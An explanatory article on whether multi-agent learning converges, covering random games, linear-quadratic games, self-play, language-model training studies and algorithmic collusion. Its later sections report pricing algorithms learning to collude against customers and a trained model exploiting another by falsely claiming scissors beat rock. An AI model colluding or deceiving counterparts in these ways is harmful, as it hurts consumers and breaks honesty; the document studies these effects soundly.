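A random game has one pure equilibrium on average. At any given joint action, a player with k actions is best-responding with probability 1/k, so the chance that all players are best-responding is one divided by the number of joint actions. The number of equilibria varies between games, though. Rinott and Scarsini showed in 2000 that the share of games with none approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of players grows, so about 63% of random games with many players have at least one.

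Potential games are extremely rare in this count. A potential game cannot contain a best-response cycle. In a game with ten players and two actions each, fixing the actions of eight players leaves a two-by-two game between the other two, and its best responses form a cycle with probability 1/8. Dividing the players into five pairs gives 1,280 such two-by-two games that share no payoff comparisons. The chance that none of them cycles is (7/8)¹²⁸⁰, which is less than 10⁻⁷⁴.

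But players can escape a cycle by using best response with inertia, where each player switches to a best response with some fixed probability each period and otherwise repeats its last action. At the intersection, two cars that both plan to rush no longer have to switch together. If each switches with probability ½, half the time exactly one does, and play stops at an equilibrium.

This rule uses only a player's own payoffs and the current joint action, and every such rule must fail in some games that have a pure equilibrium. In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexamples, play can enter a loop of joint actions where only one player wants to move at each step, and it then never leaves the loop.

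Johnston and colleagues proved that such traps are rare when there are many players with few actions each. In a random game with 20 players and two actions each, only about 20 of the million joint actions leave exactly one player wanting to move, and a trap needs several of these to form a closed loop. At a typical joint action, about ten players want to move, so play can continue in many ways. Best response with inertia is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in all but a fraction e^(−cn) of the n-player games that have one, where c is a positive constant. Simulations of 10,000 games per setting showed the same pattern with fairly small numbers of players.

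The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Johnston and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially with the number of players. The players also can't know in advance which equilibrium they will reach, because in nearly all of these games best-response moves can lead from any non-equilibrium point to any pure equilibrium. Someone who controls the order of updates could therefore steer play to the equilibrium they prefer.

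### Reconciling the two counts

The failure rates of 26% and close to zero are compatible because they cover different sets of games. Zinkevich and colleagues counted failures among all their random games, while the theorem from Johnston and colleagues leaves out games with no pure equilibrium. Best response with inertia can't settle in those games, so it fails in about 37% of all large random games.

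To apply the theorem to a Markov game, we would also have to treat each complete policy as one action, and an agent with ten states and three actions has 59,049 deterministic policies. The theorem requires the number of actions per player to be at most a constant times √(n/log n), where n is the number of players. Even if that constant were 1, the largest value the proof uses, the theorem would apply only with more than 80 billion agents. Johnston and colleagues report that when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the share of games in which every pure equilibrium remains reachable stays below one. Adding players with few choices each makes a random game easier to settle, but adding states to a Markov game gives each agent more policies and takes the game outside the theorem.

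### How far random payoffs resemble training environments

Both counts draw each agent's payoffs independently, so the agents' interests are unrelated on average. Designers usually reward a team for a common result or make one side's success the other's failure. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting makes potential games look rare, even though they model congestion well, where each agent picks a route that slows down as more agents use it. So the tiny share of potential games in their count is not evidence that designers seldom build them.

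Ties are another difference. Markov games written as one-shot games have many of them, because two policies that differ only in states that play never reaches earn exactly the same reward. In the two-state game, if play starts in state 1 and player 1 keeps, player 2 gets 0 whether it plans to keep or send in state 2. Johnston and colleagues exclude ties from their theorem and know of no comparable results for games with ties and more than two actions per player.

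Real environments also have regularities that random games lack, since nearby states usually have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This could make cycles rarer, but neither count tests whether it does. Agents in a sensibly designed environment can still have opposing interests. In Simple World Comm, a standard test environment, four or more moving agents are split into two camps, one collecting food and the other chasing the collectors.

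Kalanther and colleagues trained six agents in this environment and then trained a best response against each final policy. The largest gain an agent could make by switching was 23.90 with independent PPO, 11.14 with NePPO, and 51.78 with training on the summed rewards. These are lower limits, because a learned best response may miss part of the possible gain. Even NePPO, which is designed to find an equilibrium, had not reached one.

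## What happens when neural networks and language models are trained together

A large remaining gain, like the one Kalanther and colleagues measured in Simple World Comm, shows that a run has not reached an equilibrium, but not why. The agents may be cycling, the optimizer may be working poorly, or the run may have been too short. Researchers have isolated cycling as a cause in games with continuous states and actions that are still simple enough to solve exactly.

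### Gradient learning in linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic game, several players steer one shared system. The state z is a list of numbers, such as a vehicle's position and speed. With two players it changes by the rule

z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B₁·u₁(t) + B₂·u₂(t)

Here uᵢ is player i's push on the system, and A, B₁ and B₂ are fixed matrices. At every step, each player's loss grows with the squares of the state z and of its own push. Every player wants the state near zero, but they may care about different parts of it, and each would rather leave the pushing to the others. A policy is a set of gains Kᵢ, with uᵢ = −Kᵢ·z, which is equivalent to a neural network with a single linear layer.

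*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) studies players who each follow the gradient of their own cost at the same time, as independent policy-gradient agents do, apart from sampling error. In these games, the players' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so if learning settles, it has reached one.

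Training may never settle. Some equilibria are saddle points, where small disturbances shrink in some directions and grow in others. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that the nearby starting points from which policy gradient reaches such an equilibrium have zero volume, so players who start at random, however close to it, miss it with probability 1.

To see how often this happens, they generated two-player games in which the state had two parts and each player had two gains to learn. For each setting of the costs and the pushes, they drew 1,000 random matrices A and checked whether the equilibrium was a saddle. The share of saddles ranged from 0% to 25% across settings. It was at least 5% whenever player 2's push acted on only one part of the state, but there were no saddles in a separate set of tests that varied how the push acted. These findings are hard to reconcile because the two sets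 of tests overlap, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

In two of the games with saddles, Mazumdar and colleagues started both players within 0.25 of the equilibrium and ran gradient descent with a step size of 0.05. From different starting points, the players moved away from the equilibrium and ended up in the same repeating loop. In the first game, the fastest-growing disturbance has an eigenvalue of −0.21, so each step multiplies it by about 1.01. It takes about 66 steps to double, so a short run could easily look stable.

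In these runs, the time average of the gains did not approach the equilibrium, unlike the average of fictitious play in matching pennies. Smaller steps don't help either, because these cycles can persist at any step size, whereas oscillations in ordinary optimization usually come from steps that are too large. Estimating gradients from samples, as real learners do, also makes no difference, because unbiased estimates with shrinking steps avoid saddle points in the same way.

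Zero-sum linear-quadratic games have no equilibria of this kind. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) proved in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* that nested-gradient methods, which optimize one player's policy within each update of the other's, converge to the equilibrium. Opposed interests therefore help gradient learning converge, as they do value iteration.

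### System noise and a known end

A later result is more encouraging for general-sum games. Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium in N-player General-sum Linear-quadratic Games*, proved that a gradient method converges to the equilibrium for any number of players, from any starting point that their conditions allow. The main condition is that random noise disturbs the system at every step and is strong enough relative to the game's other parameters. In their experiments, the method converged with added noise even where it might not have converged without it.

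This noise moves the state itself, as gusts of wind move an aircraft. It is different from sampling error in the gradients and from exploration by the agents. It may help partly because it keeps every part of the state in motion, so every gain continues to affect the cost.

The two results also differ in other ways. Mazumdar and colleagues' games never end, while Hambly and colleagues' last a known number of steps, a condition that also made value iteration work. Hambly and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, which corrects each step for how strongly play excites each part of the state. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) says this method may still fail in games without noise unless the starting policies and step sizes are chosen carefully, and describes the general convergence of gradient methods in these games as not fully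 understood.

Noise alone may not guarantee convergence when a game has no end. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues, 2026) studies endless games in which the noise grows with the state and with the players' actions. The players update one at a time, using exact values instead of gradients. Convergence is guaranteed only for policies that start near an equilibrium, since such games can have several, and only if the equilibrium meets further conditions. With three or more players, the order in which they update can determine whether nearby policies converge to an equilibrium. The two cars at the intersection are a simpler example of this sensitivity to update order.

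### Self-play and populations of past policies

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself. If each version only has to beat the one before it, an agent in a game with a rock-paper-scissors structure can keep beating its previous version forever without getting better overall. StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies in real time, has some of this structure. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a defensive opening can beat the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the defender. Agents trained this way may do well against recent versions of themselves but poorly against older ones, a problem for which *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 StarCraft work of Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind.

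Lanctot and colleagues had proposed a general remedy in 2017, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It keeps every policy it has trained and repeats three steps:

1. Play the saved policies against each other and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table as a one-shot game, for example for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each agent a mixture of its saved policies.
3. Train a best response to the mixture and add it to the collection.

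In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the collection starts with rock. The best response is paper, so paper is added. In the table of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next addition is scissors. The table now contains the whole game. Its equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that. Simple self-play would have gone from scissors back to rock.

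DeepMind's AlphaStar used a related method, called league training, to reach the top rank of human StarCraft II players. Its main agents trained against themselves and against frozen past versions, and practiced more against opponents that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

These successes came in two-player zero-sum games, where the table in step 2 is easy to solve. When the players' interests only partly conflict, computing an equilibrium and choosing among several become problems again.

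PSRO can still work in a small general-sum game. In the two-state game where value iteration cycles, each player has two deterministic policies. If play is equally likely to start in either state, the full table is:

| | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 8, 2 | 3.5, 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 10.5, 5 | 0, 6 |

Starting from keep/keep, PSRO adds player 1's policy of sending, then player 2's, and stops. In the equilibrium of this table, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. These probabilities happen to match those in the stationary equilibrium, but here each player draws a policy once and sticks to it, so an opponent with a memory could identify the draw and exploit it. In larger games, PSRO may need an enormous number of policies before it stops.

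### Language models in zero-sum and cooperative games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single language model for 400 steps to play both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The prompt specified which side the model was playing. The goal was to improve reasoning. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

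Liu and colleagues also played the model against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. They take this as evidence that self-play keeps supplying an opponent of the right strength. But a model cycling slowly through strategies could produce the same figures, because each version would also narrowly beat the one before it.

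Comparing models further apart in training could help distinguish steady improvement from cycling. If each model had a true 51% win rate against the version from 16 steps earlier, and these advantages added up as they do in chess ratings, the step-384 model would beat the untrained one about 72% of the time. If the models were cycling, it might win half of those games or fewer.

Other results make a pure cycle unlikely. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed opponent, the model's win rate rose from 17.5% to 54.3% in tic-tac-toe, from 21.5% to 53.9% in Kuhn poker and from 15.6% to 33.2% in negotiation. Its strategy may still not have settled even though it improved, since a policy can get better overall while it keeps rotating among ways to bluff.

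One instability in these runs clearly came from the training update rather than from a cycle. Policy-gradient methods compare each result with a baseline and reinforce the actions that led to better results. The two sides of a game may have different prospects, for example because moving first is an advantage, so Liu and colleagues kept a separate baseline for each side. In a run on the same games without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its reasoning score fell from 44% to 40%.

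*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and one cooperative game, a small version of the card game Hanabi, in which the players share one score. It used a variant of GRPO, which samples a group of attempts and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% on a larger poker game and 22.9% on a larger version of Hanabi, neither of which it had trained on. When several copies debated questions from standard benchmarks, their average score rose by 3.5 points.

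Yuan and colleagues measured strength in competitive games by playing 1,000 games against opponents that used either tree search or an equilibrium strategy. Neither kind of opponent is well suited to finding cycles. An equilibrium opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays each action a third of the time, so a model that always plays rock and a model that rotates through all three actions both break even against it. In general, an equilibrium strategy gains from moves that are bad against it but does not exploit predictable play.

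They also trained models against a fixed expert. The tic-tac-toe model trained this way scored higher than the self-play model at tic-tac-toe (88.0 against 75.3 when moving first), but lower at Connect Four (20.4 against 30.7). The poker model scored zero in every game except Kuhn poker. A fixed opponent gives the learner a stable target, but the learner may overfit to that opponent.

### Instability when all agents share a reward

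When agents all receive the same reward and take turns best-responding, they can't cycle, because their shared return is a potential function. Training can still go badly wrong. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams of three agents to answer questions by searching for information. One agent decides whether the team needs more evidence, another runs the searches, and the third writes the answer. All three get the same reward for the final answer.

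Standard GRPO gives each attempt an advantage of (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every agent that took part gets this advantage. But some agents take part mainly in difficult attempts, so their rewards follow a different distribution. Feng and colleagues showed that the mean squared size of agent k's gradient is proportional to

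(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

apart from a correction that is usually small. Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over agent k's own actions.

For example, suppose 90% of attempts succeed, but only half of the search agent's actions belong to successful attempts. Then μ is 0.9, σ² is 0.09, μₖ is 0.5 and σₖ² is 0.25. The ratio is 0.41/0.09, so the search agent's mean squared gradient is about 4.6 times as large as it would be if its rewards matched the group's. Feng and colleagues fix this by using μₖ and σₖ in place of μ and σ, which sets the ratio to 1.

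The fix helped most when each agent was a separate model. With three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the team averaged 28.0% under standard GRPO and 43.8% with the fix, while a single agent trained with GRPO reached 42.1%. When the three agents shared one model, the fix raised the average only from 41.5% to 42.5%.

In the run that scored 28.0%, the team had learned never to call the search agent. This outcome may have been stable, because an agent that never acts gets no further training, and the others have no reason to call it if it searches badly. An optimizer fault can push a team to a poor outcome that looks like a failure to coordinate, and the team may stay there after the large gradients have passed.

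Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, also trained separate models together, but on mathematics problems where all the agents benefit from correct answers. In one test, copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct debated their answers, and training raised their average score on three benchmarks from 19.5% to 32.1%. A single trained model scored 30.0% by majority vote over four attempts. These gains show that joint training can work when the agents' interests agree, the case where the theory gives least reason to expect cycles.

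### Language models with mixed interests

Piche and colleagues note that most earlier work on training language models together was fully cooperative. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games with mixed interests. Each model played against itself and learned with GRPO, with each seat trained only on its own reward.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

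The best joint plan is to be honest about the hands and give all the coins to the player who values them more. Each player is equally likely to hold the winning hand, so a player's average payoff per round is:

| | Other player follows the plan | Other player asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan | 50 | 25 |
| Ask for everything | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Asking for everything raises a player's own reward by 2.5, whatever the other player does, and lowers the other player's reward by 25. In all three games and all the model families, training settled on greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models earned 27.5 each. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards earned 49.9 each, but against the greedy models they earned 17.5 while the greedy models earned 50.6.

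Training therefore settled in games with mixed interests. This doesn't contradict the examples of cycling, because the payoffs differ. In a single round of Trust-and-Split, the greedy choice is better against either kind of opponent, so a change by one player never gives the other a reason to switch back. In the two-state game, each player's better choice depends on what the other does.

The games last ten rounds, so players can reward and punish each other, but best responses undo this too. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, another of the three games, a player who faces tit-for-tat does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, since no punishment can follow. The best response to that strategy is to defect one round earlier, and so on, until both players defect in every round. A run that ends there has converged, but with a low payoff. Piche and colleagues found no difference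 when they made the number of rounds random.

To avoid this outcome, they adapted Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to each agent's update. The term multiplies how much the agent's action helps the other player by how well the agent has done in recent rounds. Training therefore reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, and discourages them when it has been doing badly. The result resembles tit-for-tat. In Trust-and-Split, the agents averaged 41.6 against themselves. The method is not uncoupled, because it needs the other player's rewards during training.

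The agents also played half of their games against saved past versions of themselves. Without these opponents, their average payoff in the third game, which has no messages, fell from 111.4 to 82.7, about the level of greedy play. When Piche and colleagues kept the past opponents but removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run became greedy. Training against a population can prevent some collapses, but it does not change which outcomes are equilibria.

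About a quarter of the Advantage Alignment runs failed. Piche and colleagues traced the failures to a growing gap between the probabilities the model assigned to its text during generation and those the training program calculated. This gap made the updates unreliable, and the models stopped following the required format. With another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The payoffs of the game don't explain these failures.

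### How to tell a cycle from other instability

A training run can fail to settle for at least three reasons: the game may have a cycle that learning follows, the optimizer may be making bad updates, or a network may be forgetting how to handle old opponents because it no longer meets them in training. Any of these can make the reward curve fall or oscillate. The curve can also stay flat while the policies cycle, as it did when the two policies rotated together in rock-paper-scissors.

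A useful test is to freeze every agent except one and continue training that agent. The others are then part of a fixed environment, so changes in their policies can't destabilize its training. If its training is still erratic, with sudden jumps in gradient size or malformed output, the optimizer is the likely cause. If its training settles and its return rises well above its earlier level, the original policies were not an equilibrium. Repeating the test for each agent and at several points in the run shows whether such gains keep appearing.

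Piche and colleagues ran this kind of test in Trust-and-Split. They froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, and trained Qwen-2.5-7B against it. After about 50 steps the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result after about 150 steps. When they instead trained a new learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner ended up cooperating.

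Such a test can miss a weakness if it stops too early. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a frozen Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the trained model won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. A tester who stopped after 16 steps would have concluded that Gemini's strategy was safe. The test also takes a lot of computing time. Each run by Piche and colleagues against GPT-OSS-120B took about 56 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

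The frozen-agent test shows whether an agent can still gain, but a tournament between old and new checkpoints better shows whether training is progressing or cycling. Suppose a team saves checkpoints at steps 100, 200 and 300 of a zero-sum run. If training is progressing steadily, checkpoint 300 beats both others. If it is cycling, checkpoint 200 beats 100 and 300 beats 200, but 100 beats 300.

Forgetting can produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, the team can train one new policy against all three frozen checkpoints at once. If it learns to beat them all, forgetting is the better explanation, because a single policy can counter all three strategies. If every gain against one checkpoint brings a loss against another, the game probably has a real rock-paper-scissors structure. The test is less clear if the policy can recognize its opponent from the early moves, because it can then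 play differently against each one.

When the agents have mixed interests, a game may have no winner, so a table of win rates is no longer enough. The tournament has to pair each agent's old checkpoints with the other agent's and record both payoffs, as in the two-state table above. The two-state table shows the whole best-response cycle, which a single reward curve would not.

Changing the learning rate can also help show whether an oscillation comes from the game or from overshooting. Halving the rate should roughly double the length of a cycle like the ones in linear-quadratic games, while an oscillation caused by overshooting should shrink or disappear. If it does shrink or disappear, the game could still be the cause, because smaller steps also stop some of the game's cycles when agents smooth their replies.

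Few of the studies above used these tests:

| Study | Agents' interests | Main comparison | Evidence about cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazumdar and colleagues, linear-quadratic games | Mixed | Policies over time and their averages | Found cycles |
| Liu and colleagues, SPIRAL | Opposed | Current model against itself 16 steps earlier | Gap too short to reveal a slow cycle |
| Yuan and colleagues, MARSHAL | Opposed or shared | Scores against fixed opponents and on benchmarks | Rising scores only |
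| Feng and colleagues, Dr. MAS | Shared | Gradient sizes and benchmark scores | No cycle test, but found an optimizer fault |
| Zhang and colleagues, MARTI | Shared | Benchmark scores | Rising scores only |
| Piche and colleagues, social dilemmas | Mixed | Payoffs between trained agents, and best responses to frozen models | Settled on greedy play without the added term |

None of the language-model experiments in the table trained separate models with conflicting interests on a game where best responses are known to cycle. In SPIRAL and the social-dilemma study, a single model played both sides. The clearest cycles in gradient learning therefore come from policies with two numbers per player, and it is still an open question whether language models would cycle in the same way.

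## What non-convergence means for choosing, testing and trusting trained agents

Developers who train agents together have to decide when to stop training, what to test and whether to let the agents keep learning after release. They usually make these decisions without knowing whether the game has a cycle.

### When to stop training

If training cycles instead of converging, the policies a developer saves depend on when the run happens to end. The table below shows five consecutive stopping points for value iteration in the two-state game. Each value is what a player would get from state 1 if both players used the saved policies forever.

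| Sweeps completed | Saved policies (player 1 / player 2) | Player 1's value | Player 2's value | Largest gain from switching, in either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Keep / keep | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,001 | Keep / keep | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,002 | Send / keep | 9 | 6 | 1.14 |
| 1,003 | Send / send | 0 | 6.86 | 4 |
| 1,004 | Keep / send | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A developer who stops after 1,002 sweeps gets the highest total in the table, but one more sweep reduces player 1's value from 9 to 0.

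With exact value iteration, the planner can at least detect that the values have not converged. If the last sweep changed no value by more than ε, the final policies are within εγ/(1 − γ) of an equilibrium, by a bound from Zinkevich and colleagues. The bound is the sum of the discounted errors at future steps, each at most ε before discounting, and γε + γ²ε + γ³ε + … equals εγ/(1 − γ).

Strictly, this sum limits the gap between a policy's computed value and its true value. The estimates may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best alternative, so a cautious planner should double the bound. To keep the possible gain below 0.1 when γ is 0.99, the planner has to keep sweeping until no value changes by more than about 0.001, or 0.0005 with the doubled bound. The two-state game never meets either threshold, because in the long run every sweep changes some value by at least 1.29.

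A flat reward curve in sampled training gives no such assurance. As Rawat explains, exact planning updates every state and action in each sweep, while a learner updates only the state and action it has just experienced. If play in the two-state game starts in state 1 and both players always keep, player 1 earns 1 and player 2 earns 0 at every step, so both curves are flat. Player 1 would gain by sending, but the curves don't show this because play never reaches state 2.

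A small learning rate can also hide errors. At a rate of 0.001, one update reduces an error of 5 by only 0.005. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on poor policies without any diagnostic sign. A developer therefore has to look for profitable deviations directly, using frozen-agent tests and checkpoint tournaments like those in the previous section.

### Agents that keep learning after release

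Those tests apply to frozen policies. Suppose an evaluator approves the pair of policies from sweep 1,002, and the agents then keep learning from each other. At the next update, player 2 starts sending and player 1 gets nothing. The evaluator's result was correct for the pair it tested, but it stopped applying after that update.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors. Only the actions of frozen agents and their environment change over time, but when agents adapt, their policies change too, at a pace that depends on settings such as the learning rate. The system may then cycle, amplify small disturbances or change its behaviour abruptly, even if each agent looked safe on its own.

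The evidence for these dynamics is uneven. For feedback loops, Hammond and colleagues cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash shows that automated agents can react to each other faster than people can intervene, but it isn't an example of agents cycling through policies as they learn.

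Zinkevich and colleagues describe cycles, as does a 2024 study of automated bidding by Paes Leme and colleagues. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding your true value is always a best response. Paes Leme and colleagues showed that learning bidders may never settle on their true values, in which case the auction fails to produce the honest bidding it was designed for.

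Chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to completely different behaviour, occurs in many mathematical models of learning and becomes more common as agents are added. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in frontier AI systems. They add that most research on unstable dynamics had used small, abstract games and simple learners. In one of the few examples with large models, two models passed their outputs back and forth, and the first input determined whether the loop was stable. According to the announcement of their report, *New report multi agent risks from advanced AI*, most of the dynamics the report covers had not yet emerged.

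For safety-critical systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses, a return to earlier policies when behaviour crosses a threshold, coordinated or staggered updates, and limits on the size and frequency of updates. Earlier results suggest when these measures would work. Staggered updates end the cycle at the intersection, where both cars keep switching at once, but not the one in matching pennies. Smaller updates help agents with smoothed replies, but the cycles in linear-quadratic games can persist at any step size. Returning to an earlier policy restores tested behaviour, but if that policy was part of a cycle, the cycle starts again when learning resumes.

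Documentation also has to change, because a model card, the usual summary of how developers built a model and how well it performs, covers a single system that is frozen before release. Hammond and colleagues recommend "reward reports" for systems that learn online and "ecosystem graphs" for groups of connected systems.

Evaluators could also test ways of adapting instead of fixed policies. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) do this for sellers in repeated price competition. They play reinforcement-learning, bandit and language-model strategies against each other, record the payoffs, and map which strategies are best responses to which. A loop in such a map would be a sign that developers who keep replacing their strategies may cycle through the same ones, even if each strategy performs steadily.

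### Settling on a harmful outcome

Training that converges can still harm people outside the game. For example, the firms in Wang and Wu's model can settle on restricting output. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) shows that whether learners compete or collude can depend on what they remember.

In Possnig's model, each learner estimates the value of its actions and moves its policy towards the one that looks best, with some random noise, in small steps that shrink over time. Possnig proves that these learners reach an equilibrium with positive probability if small disturbances to it die out under continuous best-response adjustment. If some small disturbance grows, they never settle there. They may also end up in a cycle.

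Possnig applies this to two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. The price is partly random but tends to fall as total output rises. Each firm's program conditions its output on a memory with two possible states, A and B. Possnig compares two kinds of memory:

- The first records whether the last price was low (A) or high (B).
- The second switches to the other state after a low price and stays in the same state after a high one.

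With the first kind, the firms can learn the competitive equilibrium whenever it is stable without memory. With the second, that equilibrium can become unstable, and the firms can instead learn to collude by producing little in state A and a lot in state B. In A, a firm is tempted to produce more, but extra output makes a low price more likely, and a low price would move both firms to B. In B, a firm is tempted to produce less, but this makes a high price more likely, which would keep both firms in B.

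An earlier version of *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) gives a numerical example with a discount factor of 0.98. If a rival raises its output slightly in both states, a firm's best response is to cut its own by half as much, so the disturbance dies out. But if the rival produces slightly less in A and slightly more in B, then with the second kind of memory, A becomes the better state. The firm wants to produce less in A, to avoid a switch, and more in B, to cause one, so its best response is to make the same change as the rival, but 1.78 times as large. The rival then does the same, and both firms move away from the competitive equilibrium.

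In that equilibrium, each firm produces 1.58 units. In the collusive one, each produces 1.52 in one state and 1.94 in the other, so average output is below the competitive level only if the firms spend less than about a seventh of their time in the high-output state. The example demonstrates the mechanism but is little help in estimating how much customers would lose.

Possnig ran 96 simulations of 25,000 periods with each kind of memory, starting close to the competitive equilibrium. Every run with the first kind stayed there, while every run with the second left, and most of those gathered around one of two collusive equilibria, which are mirror images with A and B exchanged. Starting points spread across almost the whole range of outputs led to the same split. The simulated firms used exact Q-values, so the runs don't show how quickly or reliably learners that estimate their Q-values would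 collude.

Possnig suggests that competition authorities could restrict the information that pricing algorithms use. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) extends the analysis to firms that set prices, and examines both limits on data inputs and a requirement for competition among software providers. Limits on data alone may miss the problem described above, because both kinds of memory use only past prices. A regulator would also have to inspect how each program summarises those prices.

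Learners with longer memories can settle on many more outcomes. *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see each other's actions and repeatedly play a potential game, where best responses always stop. If the learners remember enough, are patient enough and make few enough mistakes, they have some chance of settling close to any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. The theorem guarantees only that this chance is above zero, but even so, a regulator can infer little from convergence about whether the outcome is competitive.

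Collusion may also arise without memory-based punishment. In *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), trading agents learn to keep asset prices too high because overpricing raises the total wealth of everyone who holds the asset, which gives agents with competing goals a shared interest.

Human involvement can work against collusion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants acted as competing firms. One group set prices themselves, another could hand pricing to a self-learning algorithm known to collude, and a third could follow or override the algorithm's advice. Prices were lower in both groups with the algorithm than in the group without it. An audit that runs pricing programs only against each other could therefore overstate how much they would collude in use.

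### What each remedy costs

The two-state game is small enough to compare several ways of ending its cycle. The values are again from state 1.

| Remedy | Player 1's value | Player 2's value | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner assigns the stationary equilibrium | 4 | 5.3 | Both reward tables, and no further learning |
| Planner enforces send/keep | 9 | 6 | Authority over player 2 |
| Player 1 commits to a policy first | 8.4 | 5.3 | A commitment that player 1 can't revise |
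| Each player draws one policy from a trained population | 4.8 | 4.2 | Repeated best-response training |
| Softmax replies at temperature 0.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 | Acceptance of a remaining gain of 0.33 |
| Player 1 pays player 2 0.3 for each keep | 8.1 | 6.9 | Both reward tables, and a way to pay |

A central planner can assign the stationary equilibrium if the game is small enough to solve, but a small deviation can upset it if the agents keep learning. If player 2 sends 40% of the time instead of the required 42%, player 1's best response is to send every time, and the cycle begins again. A planner with authority over both agents could instead impose send/keep, which is better for both, but player 2 would have to give up a gain of 1.14 in state 2.

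**Shared payoff information** lets the agents make the planner's calculation themselves, which suits a company that owns all the agents. Competing companies may not want to reveal their rewards and may have reason to misreport them. Sharing rewards honestly might also make it easier for these companies to coordinate against their customers.

**A leader who commits first** can help both sides. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give this example, with the row player's payoff first:

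| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does. When the row player chooses Down, the column player learns to choose Left, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up instead, the column player learns to choose Right, and they get 3 and 2.

In the two-state game, player 1 can commit to sending slightly less than two thirds of the time. Keeping is then player 2's best response, and player 1's value rises from 4 to about 8.4 while player 2 loses almost nothing. Player 1 has to commit to its whole policy, because moving first within each state does not help here. It also has to keep that commitment rather than send every time, which would raise its value to 9 only until player 2 reacted.

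Commitment can also hurt the follower. If the row player in the table above commits to playing Up just over a third of the time, the column player still answers with Right but gets only about 0.67, less than the 1 it gets without any commitment. The row player gets about 3.67. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too. Ransomware, for instance, is more effective if victims can be sure that paying will restore their data.

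**A population of opponents**, as in league training, protects against strategies that beat only the latest version of an agent. Variety also matters because, according to Hammond and colleagues, a negotiating agent trained against too few styles of bargaining may become badly overconfident. But the full payoff table grows quickly. With 100 saved policies per agent, it has 10,000 combinations for two agents and a million for three. A population also doesn't remove bad equilibria, as we saw with the greedy language models in the previous section.

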